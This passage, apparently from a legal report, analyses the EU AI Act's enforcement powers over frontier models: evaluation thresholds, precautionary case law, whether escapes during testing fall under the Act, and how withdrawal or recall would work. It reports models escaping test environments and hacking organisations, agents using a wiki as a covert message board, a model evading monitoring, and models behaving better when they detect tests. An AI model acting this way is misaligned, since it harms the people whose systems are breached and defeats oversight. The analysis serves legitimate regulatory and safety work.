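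If there was a breach, the admission would make it easier for the Commission to fine the provider, because Article 101 requires a finding that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that recorded its doubts and then went ahead cannot easily claim that it overlooked them.

#### Interim measures

An interim measure requires an apparent infringement, urgency and a risk of serious damage. The invented statement could meet the first condition. To show the other two, the Commission would need to know what the model can do and what people have connected it to. The same uncertainty is much more urgent if the model runs with administrator rights in hospital networks than if people use it to summarise documents. Even if all three conditions were met, there would still be doubts about whether the Commission was allowed to create this power.

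The table shows how far each admission gets the Commission by itself.

| Power or condition | General warning | Limitation in a system card | Model Report: risk cannot be shown to be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Enough, though no admission is needed | Enough | Enough |
| Qualified alert | Not enough, because it identifies no concrete risk | Enough if it describes specific dangerous behaviour; a caveat about testing is not | Probably enough, if the Panel learns of it |
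| Evaluation | Legally possible, but a weak reason | Enough | Enough |
| "Serious and substantiated concern" | Not enough | Only opens an inquiry; the concern must come from an evaluation | Only opens an inquiry; the concern must come from an evaluation |
| Breach of Article 55 | No evidence of one | Usually none, unless it reveals a missing test or safeguard | Probably a breach if the developer keeps supplying the model without further safeguards; no court has decided |
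| Interim measure | Not enough | More evidence needed of an infringement and urgent danger | More evidence needed of urgent danger; doubtful legal basis |

### When is a concern "serious and substantiated"?

The Commission can request specific mitigations only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Act does not define this phrase, and "serious" could refer to how bad the harm would be, how strong the evidence is, or both.

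The Act's definition of systemic risk, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, covers "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" as well as actual ones. This helps a regulator, because a developer that has described a danger in its own report will find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. But the Act also defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and admitting that a harm *could* happen doesn't show how likely it is.

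#### Could reading the developer's report count as an evaluation?

The AI Office might not need access to a model to evaluate it, since access seems to be optional under Article 92, which provides that the Commission "may" request it. The Office could consult the AI Board, study the developer's own test results and treat this as an evaluation. A Model Report contains a lot of material for such an evaluation, and an admission in it could then lead to a request for mitigation within weeks.

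This reading is probably wrong. Article 91 of the Act deals with documents, and one of the two grounds for an evaluation is that those documents are insufficient. An evaluation must therefore involve more than rereading them. The office can still get most of the benefit by using the admission to choose its tests. If OpenAI reports that Astra tried to get past a barrier in 19% of runs, the office can rerun that test with OpenAI's materials and add harder versions. The results would then come from an evaluation under Article 92, which would remove the legal difficulty.

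#### What if the AI Office cannot tell either?

The question is harder if the AI Office tests the model and also fails to reach a conclusion. The answer should then depend on why it failed.

If the testers simply ran out of time, they have learned little about the model, and a court would be unlikely to accept their lack of results as a substantiated concern.

If they ran many tests and saw no failures, they can at least calculate how high the failure rate might still be. Suppose each run has the same unknown probability *p* of failure, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this at 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit, which is approximately:

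*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If customers give the model 10 million similar tasks a day, there could still be up to 10,000 failures a day. That would be tolerable if a failure meant a badly formatted spreadsheet, but hardly tolerable if it meant that the model had copied itself to another company's servers. A clean test result can therefore support a serious concern, provided the testers have also shown that the model can carry out the harmful act. Otherwise, 0.1% is only the highest rate that the tests have not ruled out, and the true rate could be zero.

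The calculation does not work if the model recognises the tests, because it may then behave differently in them than it does elsewhere. Both companies have acknowledged this problem. OpenAI considers what it calls evaluation awareness when interpreting its alignment results, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. More runs of the same test would not help. But the AI Office might be able to show that the model behaves better when it sees signs of a test, which would be positive evidence that the reassuring results are unreliable. Combined with a proven ability to cause serious harm, that evidence would probably be enough for a substantiated concern, even though nobody could estimate the probability of that harm.

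The text supports this reading because it requires evidence for a concern, not a measured risk. But no court has decided whether an inconclusive evaluation can be enough, and a developer would certainly contest it.

### The case that uncertainty is enough

The best argument for letting the Commission act on an admission is that the developer is responsible for assessing the risk. Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks, and "possible" suggests that the duty begins before anyone has shown that a risk is real. The developer also built the model, knows most about it and earns money from it. If it cannot say whether a risk is acceptable, it would be odd to require the Commission to prove that the risk is unacceptable. That requirement would make a developer that understood its model poorly harder to regulate than one that understood it well.

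The precautionary principle strengthens this argument. The EU treaties make it a basis of environmental policy, and the EU courts have extended it to public health and safety. An early case concerned the ban on British beef exports during the BSE (mad cow disease) epidemic. The Court of Justice held in 1998 that when the existence or extent of a health risk is uncertain, the EU institutions may take protective measures without waiting for its reality and seriousness to become fully apparent.

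In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld an EU ban on adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council had imposed the ban because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria in humans. Nobody had proved that the additive was making people ill, and an EU scientific committee had concluded that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The court accepted that the Council could depart from the committee's conclusion if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

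The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Gowan* in 2010. The Commission had authorised the fungicide fenarimol for only 18 months and only some crops, because of fears that it might disrupt hormones. The science was unsettled, and the company argued that the assessment had found the substance safe enough. The court upheld the restrictions. It said that when studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but real harm to health remains likely if the risk materialises, the precautionary principle can justify restrictive measures that are objective and non-discriminatory.

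An AI developer's admission can closely resemble the evidence in these cases. There is a plausible way for harm to occur and some worrying test results, but nobody can say how likely the harm is. On this view, the Commission should not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

### The case that uncertainty is not enough

The same judgments also limit what authorities may do. In *Pfizer*, the court held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical view of the risk, based on scientifically unverified conjecture. The available data must adequately support the risk, even if they do not prove it. In *Gowan*, the Court of Justice required the authority to identify the potentially harmful consequences and then carry out a comprehensive assessment based on the most reliable scientific data and the latest international research. An authority that only quotes a developer's doubts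 has not made such an assessment.

The court in *Pfizer* also rejected the idea that a product must carry zero risk. This seriously undermines the argument that a developer's admission that "we cannot rule it out" should be sufficient. No developer can prove that its model will never deceive anyone, so if that admission were enough, the Commission could withdraw every frontier model. The admission would not distinguish a careless company from a careful one, and a decision to act against one of them would look arbitrary.

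EU law generally requires companies to provide evidence of safety and obtain authorisation before they sell medicines or pesticides. The AI Act instead lets developers release general-purpose models without the Commission's approval, and the Commission has to justify any later intervention. Treating uncertainty as a sufficient reason for withdrawal would come close to creating an authorisation system that lawmakers did not adopt.

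The precautionary principle affects how an authority may use its existing powers but does not give it new ones. It may help the Commission to show that an evaluation supports a concern, but it cannot remove Article 93's requirement for an evaluation. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention the principle, although a recital of the voluntary Code does.

### How might a court decide?

A developer's admission of uncertainty cannot replace the evaluation that must come before a request for specific mitigations. On most other points, the case law helps the Commission more than its reputation suggests. The authorities won both *Pfizer* and *Gowan*, which are often cited for the rule against acting on hypothetical risks, even though their evidence was incomplete. The judges did not require them to resolve the scientific dispute first.

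A concern based on Astra's ability to evade monitoring would not be hypothetical in the sense of *Pfizer*, because OpenAI observed this in tests. A phrase like "unchecked alien intelligence" would not be enough on its own. OpenAI could reply that it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Those facts would not make the concern hypothetical, but they would bear on how likely harm is, and therefore on how severe a measure the Commission could justify.

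The invented Model Report falls in between. The developer has observed that the model recognises tests, but does not know what this implies. If the AI Office confirmed the observation and showed that the model could do serious damage, the Commission would have a good argument under *Gowan* for requesting mitigation. If the office did not test the model at all, the Commission would have only the developer's admission of uncertainty, which is weak support for anything beyond further investigation.

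The precautionary principle could matter most for requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, because the provision on them contains no express standard of evidence. But the Commission would still have to choose a proportionate measure. The restrictions in *Gowan* were limited in time and still allowed some uses. A comparable measure for an AI model might allow only vetted customers to use its autonomous features for six months, while the AI Office and the developer carry out specified tests. A court would accept this much more readily than an indefinite withdrawal based on the same evidence.

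The Commission would also have to consider the consequences of restricting or withdrawing a model. In 2018 the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not properly compared the consequences of acting and not acting. Hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on a leading AI model, and an order that ignored the effect on them would be vulnerable to annulment even if the concern about the model was well founded.

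It is still uncertain whether the courts would apply these judgments to AI models. They probably would where a model threatens health or safety, because the principle is not tied to any particular technology. It is less clear that they would for risks such as mass manipulation or damage to democratic debate, because the existing cases are mostly about substances, food and disease.

### Would enforcement make developers less candid?

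If an honest statement of doubt leads to requests, tests and possibly a fine, lawyers will advise companies to make fewer such statements. The usual reply, that a company risks more by hiding its doubts, is largely true of what it tells the AI Office but much less true of what it tells the public.

The Code requires signatories to send the office a detailed Model Report and to keep records of their key decisions about risk, so that they can provide these on request. A developer that leaves a doubt out of its Model Report may therefore still have it in its records, which the office could later request.

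Independent evaluators may also reveal a weakness that a company plays down. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

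The fine for misleading information probably covers only replies to formal requests, so a vague Model Report might break the Code without exposing the developer to that fine. The Commission can reduce this gap by formally requesting the report and asking which safety questions the developer's staff had recorded as unresolved when the model was released. If the developer then knowingly supplies a misleading document and does not correct it, the fine should apply.

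A company that avoids learning about its model is harder to deal with. If it never looked for sabotage, it can truthfully report that it knows of none. That answer is neither incomplete nor misleading, so the Commission would have to rely on the duty to test, which under the Code includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A company that skips this testing has probably broken the Code, and quite possibly Article 55, but the Commission has to notice which tests are missing, and that takes more expertise than spotting an alarming sentence.

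Companies are most likely to remove admissions of uncertainty from their public statements, because much of what they publish about safety is voluntary. The Code requires summaries at most, and the Commission cannot fine a company under Article 101 for publishing a shorter system card. A cautious company could disclose its doubts only in the confidential Model Report. The AI Office would lose no information, but outside researchers would have less to check, customers would know less about what they were buying, and the Scientific Panel would have less material for its alerts.

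Developers could easily remove some useful detail from their risk reports. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks its argument about misalignment into claims of different strength. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but claims only that catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it existed, is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can therefore see that the argument depends much more on the first claim than on the second. A cautious lawyer might have replaced both with a statement that the overall risk is low, which would match the company's view but be much less informative.

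Companies have shown little sign so far of disclosing less. On 9 September 2026, five weeks after the Commission's powers began to apply, OpenAI revised the Astra system card to explain the limitations of its alignment tests at greater length. Anthropic had disclosed its increased uncertainty eight days earlier. But these are only two companies, and the Commission had not yet fined anyone. OpenAI may also have been responding to criticism of the original card. If an early case relied heavily on a voluntary admission, other developers might disclose less.

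How much companies disclose also depends on decisions that have little to do with the Act. Martino Lena writes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Lena argues that either decision may have been reasonable, but that regulators should not have to depend on companies' good faith for information.

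The Commission could make it less risky for developers to admit uncertainty while remaining free to act on the facts they disclose. Under the Code, an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but no similar assurance covers reports of uncertainty. The AI Office could announce that it will not treat a stated limitation by itself as evidence of an infringement, and that the Commission will consider prompt and full disclosure when deciding on a fine. The Office could also start by questioning companies whose reports contain no unresolved doubts, because such a report on a model as capable as Astra would be more suspicious than OpenAI's.

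## What has the AI Office done so far, and do its powers reach models still in testing?

As far as is publicly known, the only formal power the AI Office had used by early December 2026 was its power to request information. The Commission had announced no infringement, no fine and no request to restrict or withdraw a model. It was reportedly preparing its first formal proceedings, against OpenAI and Anthropic, over models that broke into other organisations' systems during testing. It is uncertain whether the Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

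### August: the first formal requests

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began to apply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that there were more than 30 recipients. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said one set of questions covered safety and security and the other mainly covered copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler concludes that the office now expects companies to have checked whether the rules cover their models, written the required documents, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

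These requests were routine supervision and did not imply that the Commission suspected anyone. They went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. But according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, later said, on 9 October, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Both accounts could be true, since the round had two strands and more than 30 recipients.

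Virkkunen also said the safety questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she also mentioned external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

### September: an incident report and a mention of recall

On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about AI agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the incident two days earlier. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Cornelißen cites a press report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the agents for weeks.

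By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The testing was apparently separate from the AI Office's power to evaluate models under Article 92.

The next day, a journalist asked at the Commission's daily briefing about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models and demand mitigations, and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was listing what the Act allows, and his answer had no legal effect on either company.

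### October: the requests about containment failures

The next round concerned two incidents from the summer, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. OpenAI said in July that its models had breached Hugging Face after leaving a test environment. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and had attacked and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

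Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026). The office had promised this sequence, with informal exchanges first and formal powers if those fell short.

The Scientific Panel also held a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the meeting dealt with loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The experts warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)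 relays these warnings from the Euronews report.

After that meeting, the Panel contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes what the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic:

- in which instances, without exception, their models had breached containment;
- whether the EU was affected;
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result.

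Since Euronews reported the requests only five days after the meeting, either the Panel worked quickly or the office sent some of the questions later.

These requests are much more pointed than those in August. The first question also covers more than the two known incidents, so a company that left out an escape that isn't public would risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

### November and December: the replies

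The Panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person. The AI Office briefed it on the first enforcement actions, and the members discussed their initial work on evaluations, loss of control and other risks. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open in December, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. That was still the position in Stanciuc's article of 6 December. Opening proceedings would not establish an infringement.

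### What the Act exempts

Two provisions in Article 2 limit how far the Act reaches into a developer's laboratory.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". In Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the article also requires such work to comply with other EU law and does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The exclusion depends on when the activity takes place rather than its purpose, so it can cover a commercial company testing a product it hopes to sell next month.

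Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion depends on purpose and can last for a model's whole life. Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the result is released or put into service. A model that OpenAI or Anthropic was testing as a possible product would not qualify under Article 2(6), so the dispute is mainly about Article 2(8).

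Developers can also argue, without relying on Article 2(8), that Chapter V does not apply to a model in testing. The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes prototypes and research models not yet on the market, so such a model would not yet qualify.

### Does an escape bring a model within the Act?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks lawmakers never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an escaped agent into service. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) had already listed the Act's relevance during development and the limits of the research exemption as unclear in April 2025, before the incidents.

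A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed that the office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU.

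The official's position makes practical sense. If the Act did not apply before release, a developer would face fewer consequences under it for a model that broke into European companies during testing than for one that did so after release, even though the harm would be the same.

However, the wording of the Act gives this position little support. The Act mentions a significant impact on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk, but under Article 2, whether the Act applies at all depends on whether a provider has placed a model on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its models broke in, and it is hard to describe an accident as a supply, even if it does a lot of damage.

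The comparison with a virus does not help much either, because biosafety rules apply inside the laboratory, before anything escapes, whereas Article 2(8) deliberately exempts laboratory work from the Act. The developers could also quote the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, which states that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation" and does not mention escapes.

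Two other provisions might help the Commission, though neither fits well. One is the exception for testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. For high-risk systems, such tests need an approved plan and, normally, participants' informed consent. Lawmakers evidently had organised trials in mind, and a model that leaves its test environment against its developer's wishes is not part of one. The Commission would have a better argument if a developer had knowingly connected the model to the live internet as part of the test.

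The other is Article 2(1)(c), which extends the Act to providers outside the EU when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". An agent is an AI system, and its commands are arguably output, but it would be odd to say that the victim of a break-in had used those commands. The provision also concerns systems, while the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk concern models.

### The case based on models already on sale

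The Commission could act without winning that argument. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk in the EU, and Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate those models' risks, including any that stem from development. The Commission could treat the incidents as evidence that the companies did this badly.

Suppose a company decided that a model was safe to sell partly because tests showed it could not get past ordinary security measures. A few months later, a related model gets past them when the same team tests it with similar methods. The Commission could then investigate whether the team had underestimated the first model too, using the second model's test only as evidence. Article 2(8) does not apply to the first model, which is already on sale, and nothing in it prevents the Commission from using a test of one model as evidence about another.

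Bloomberg's sources describe the possible case slightly differently, as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission put it that way, the companies would reply that the Act exempts internal research. The Commission would do better to name a model on the market and show what was wrong with the risk assessment for that model.

The Commission would still have to prove the connection. The companies could say that the tested models were more capable than the ones on sale, or that the testers had removed safeguards that customers cannot remove. One escape also does not prove that an earlier assessment was intentionally or negligently poor, which the Commission must show before it can impose a fine.

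The Commission could use the companies' answers about what they have changed. If a company rewrote its whole risk assessment after the escape, the Commission could ask why the old one had been good enough for the models already on sale. If it changed nothing, the Commission could ask whether it is still relying on a method that has failed. A company that rewrote its assessment should be in the better position, because Article 55 requires companies to learn from incidents, and punishing it for doing so would encourage others to leave their methods alone.

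The hacking itself may break other laws. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### When does a model's life cycle begin?

The Commission's 2025 Guidelines support the case based on risk assessment. The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Any further development by the provider is part of the same life cycle.

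Signatories of the Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also accept that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle, including before it is on the market. Their promise to proceed only if the risks are acceptable also covers development.

This appears to contradict Article 2(8), which prevails in any conflict because the Guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission acknowledges in them, and the Code is voluntary. But the two can be read together. A developer's duties become enforceable when it places the model on the market, and on that day it must be able to show an adequate assessment, which requires work that began much earlier. On this reading, the Commission could not intervene during the tests, but after the release it could examine how the developer had carried them out. An escape during testing would therefore become relevant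 to enforcement if the company later sold the same model.

The Act's duty to notify the Commission supports this reading because it can apply before training ends. Lawmakers evidently considered at least some matters before release to be the Commission's concern.

The Guidelines may also help the Commission because they treat further development by the same provider as part of the existing model's life cycle, not as a new model. Suppose a company completes one large pre-training run and sells version 1 in March. It then trains the model further, and version 2 escapes during testing in June. Under the Guidelines, both versions are the same model, which has been on the market since March. The June test would then not be "prior to" its placing on the market, so the exemption would no longer apply.

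A court might doubt the Commission's reading because developers often release several versions based on the same pre-training run. Established companies would then have little of the exemption, while a newcomer with no product on sale would keep all of it. The argument would also fail if version 2 came from a new pre-training run. Press reports describe the models in both incidents as not yet on the EU market, but they may still have shared a pre-training run with a model on sale. The AI Office could find out with a request for information.

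Scannell is probably right that Article 2(8) protects the testing of a genuinely new model, even if the test goes badly wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic are still within the Commission's reach, because both have other models on the market, and the incidents raise reasonable questions about how the companies assessed those models.

### Models that a company uses but never sells

The dispute also matters for models that a developer keeps for itself. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. In May 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the most advanced internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones. Some models may never be released.

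Suppose a Californian company trains a new model and decides it is too risky to sell, but lets its engineers, including some in Dublin, use it to write code for the next model. Article 2(8) may no longer apply because the company has finished testing the model. The question is then whether the company has placed the model on the market without selling it.

Pistillo describes two ways of arguing that a model used internally has been placed on the market. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include making a model available for use in the provider's own business. The EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation supports this reading, because it defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in the trader's own business. The weakness, which Pistillo acknowledges, is that this reading removes most of the difference between placing something on the market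 and putting it into service. The Act uses both terms for AI systems but only the first for models.

Pistillo prefers an argument based on Recital 97:

1. To be useful to the engineers, the model needs an interface, access to files and other tools. Together these form an AI system.
2. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", which the company does when it gives the system to its staff in Dublin.
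3. Recital 97 provides that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
4. The duties in Chapter V then apply to the model.

This argument is fairly strong, but the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The company would say that writing experimental code is such a process. The Commission could reply that the code is essential if the company's commercial models depend on it.

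Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve shows how hard it is to decide whether internal use is "essential" to serving customers. It has improved the efficiency of Google's data centres, its chip design and the training of the models it runs on. All of this benefits Google's customers, but Google could presumably have served them without it. The Act covers almost all internal use if "essential" only means useful, but leaves out a lot of important internal use if it means indispensable.

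The condition about people's rights may give the Commission its best textual argument about escapes. If an internally used model broke into a European company and exposed its customers' data, the model's developer could no longer claim that nobody's rights were affected, and the exception would no longer apply. However, this argument works only for models already in use inside the company, so it doesn't bring a model still in testing within the Act.

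The company could also stop its Dublin engineers from using the system. If only staff in California used it, the company would no longer be supplying it for its own use in the Union, and the second step of Pistillo's argument would fail. The California staff could still send their results to Dublin, but the provision on output used in the Union covers AI systems, and few of the rules for systems apply to a coding assistant.

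The company could instead say that it uses the model only for scientific research, a term the Act does not define. Pistillo looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research from product development by scale and purpose. On that basis, Article 2(6) would cover small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. It would not cover a model that speeds up work on the next commercial product. Scale is a poor test, though, because pure research can also be very large, as with the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is a better test, but a discovery from pure research may still end up in a product.

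### What remains uncovered

The table applies the likelier readings to several situations.

| Situation | Do the duties in Chapter V apply? |
|---|---|
| A company tests a genuinely new model behind closed doors | No. If it later sells the model, the Commission can examine the tests |
| The new model escapes during those tests and harms people in the EU | The Commission says yes, but the text gives it little support |
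| Researchers build a model solely for scientific experiments | No |
| Staff outside the EU use an unreleased model for internal work that no product or service depends on | Probably not |
| Staff in the EU use an unreleased model to help develop commercial models | Disputed; it depends mainly on whether the work is "essential" to a product or service |
| An unreleased model runs an essential part of a service that the company sells in the EU | Yes |

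This leaves some of the most capable models with the least supervision. A company that is unsure whether a model is safe may hold it back from the public but still let thousands of employees use it, and those employees could give the model access to the company's code and computing power. If the model falls outside Chapter V, the Act does not require the company to protect the model's weights from theft or to report an escape.

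The Code of Practice fills part of this gap for signatories. They are expected to consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and to describe in the Model Report how they have used the model to develop or oversee other models. But the Code is voluntary, and Model Reports are normally due only when a model goes on the market.

Lawmakers could close the gap with a sentence or two. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. Pistillo argues that leaving such use out of the EU Act would be strange, because the rules for AI systems could apply to a weak, specialised model used internally but not to a much more capable general-purpose one. This is a good reason to amend the Act, but a weaker reason for a court to assume that it already covers internal use.

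Even where the Act applies to an internal model, the power to restrict, withdraw or recall it would achieve little, because the company does not supply it to anyone. The Commission would instead have to request mitigations, such as limits on what the model may access inside the company, and the AI Office would first need to evaluate the unreleased model.

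## Could an order be carried out, and would it survive in court?

A provider can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the provider's own servers, but nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A court would probably uphold a temporary restriction based on proper tests, but a full withdrawal would be much harder to defend. Either way, the provider would usually have to obey the order while it waited for a judgment.

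### What do "withdraw" and "recall" mean for a model?

Article 93 lets the Commission have "the model" withdrawn or recalled, but the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain off the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after it has reached deployers, the people and organisations that use it. Restriction is clearer because the definition of "making available on the market" expressly includes models.

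A provider could argue that the Commission cannot base such a severe order on the undefined words "withdraw" and "recall". The argument would probably fail, because both words have a settled meaning in EU product law and lawmakers plainly meant them to have some effect on models. A court would most likely apply the existing definitions to models, but extend recall to cover companies that build their own systems on a model as well as deployers, because many of a model's direct customers are such companies.

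Both definitions depend on what a measure *aims* to do. A provider that takes every reasonable step towards a recall has therefore arguably complied, even if some copies stay in use. The Commission should list the steps it wants, because an order simply to "recall the model" would leave room for dispute about how much the provider has to do.

### From an API to a download

Customers who use a model through an API never hold a copy of it. The provider can block particular accounts, switch off a feature or stop serving the EU. Withdrawal and recall are then nearly the same, because ending the supply also ends existing customers' use.

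An American case shows how quickly a model can be withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. According to a news report Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to comply. An EU order should be easier to follow, because it would depend on where the provider supplies the model. The provider could roughly determine this from billing and internet addresses, although some users would hide their location. It would also have to deal with foreign software companies that use its API abroad and sell the resulting product in Europe, probably by forbidding this in their contracts.

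If another company has built the model into a product, the effect of an order depends on who runs the model. A product that uses the provider's API loses the model as soon as the provider cuts it off. A company that runs its own licensed copy can keep using it until it deletes that copy. Article 93 lets the Commission make requests only to the model's provider, which would have to rely on its contracts to make the other company stop. National authorities supervise most systems that other companies build on a model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, but to act they would need to find a problem with the system under the rules for systems.

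Recall hardly works for a model whose weights anyone can download. The provider can delete the official files, warn the users it knows about and ask other websites to remove their copies, but it cannot disable a copy on someone else's computer. The Commission would also have trouble acting against those websites, because the Act defines a "distributor" as someone who makes an AI *system* available, and a file of weights is only a component of a system. People who have modified the weights slightly do not become providers either, so for many copies the Commission would have nobody to send a request to.

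| How the provider supplies the model | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or app on the provider's servers | Block some users or features | Stop serving the EU | Much the same as withdrawal |
| Copy licensed to another company | Refuse some new customers | Issue no more licences or copies | Have customers delete their copies, if the contracts allow it |
| Weights that anyone can download | Offer downloads only to vetted users | Delete the official files | Ask users to delete their copies; many will remain |

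The Commission therefore has to act before a provider publishes the weights. If a company already sells a model through an API and plans to release its weights, the Commission could request that the company keep offering it only through the API. This is probably the most useful way to apply Article 93 to open-weight models. Article 93 is less useful for a model that is not yet on the market in any form, because Chapter V generally does not apply to such a model. The Commission could try an interim measure, but the legal basis for one is doubtful.

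### Outside the EU market

Making a model available means supplying it on the EU market, so an order under Article 93 does not stop the provider from training the model, using it internally or selling it elsewhere. The American order went further and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A provider might withdraw its model worldwide, as Anthropic did, but the Commission could not require it to.

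A withdrawal protects Europeans from some dangers better than others. If a chatbot manipulates its European users, taking it off the EU market removes most of the problem. But criminals outside the EU can still use a withdrawn model for cyberattacks on European hospitals.

Whether an order could stop an AI agent that ignores its instructions depends mainly on where the agent runs. Perez warns that if an agent is stopped at one point, its activity may continue elsewhere. Once the provider cuts off the model, an agent working in a European company's network can no longer plan anything, but any ordinary program it has already installed there will keep running until someone finds it.

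### Effects on customers, and milder measures

A business that depends on a withdrawn model has to switch to another one, rewrite its instructions and test its product again. This may be a nuisance if the product is an office assistant, but a hospital may need weeks to check that the replacement is safe. The Commission could reduce the damage by barring new customers at once and giving existing ones more time, unless the danger comes from the existing uses.

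It could also choose something short of a full withdrawal. All three of the following happened in 2026, although not under EU law:

- *Removing a capability.* Claude Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.
- *Limiting the users.* Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.
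- *Delaying a release.* OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

A filter works best when the developer knows which ability is dangerous. A developer that fears its model may deceive people does not know which requests to block. It would do better to limit what the model can access, for example by blocking access to payment systems and to the controls that monitor the model.

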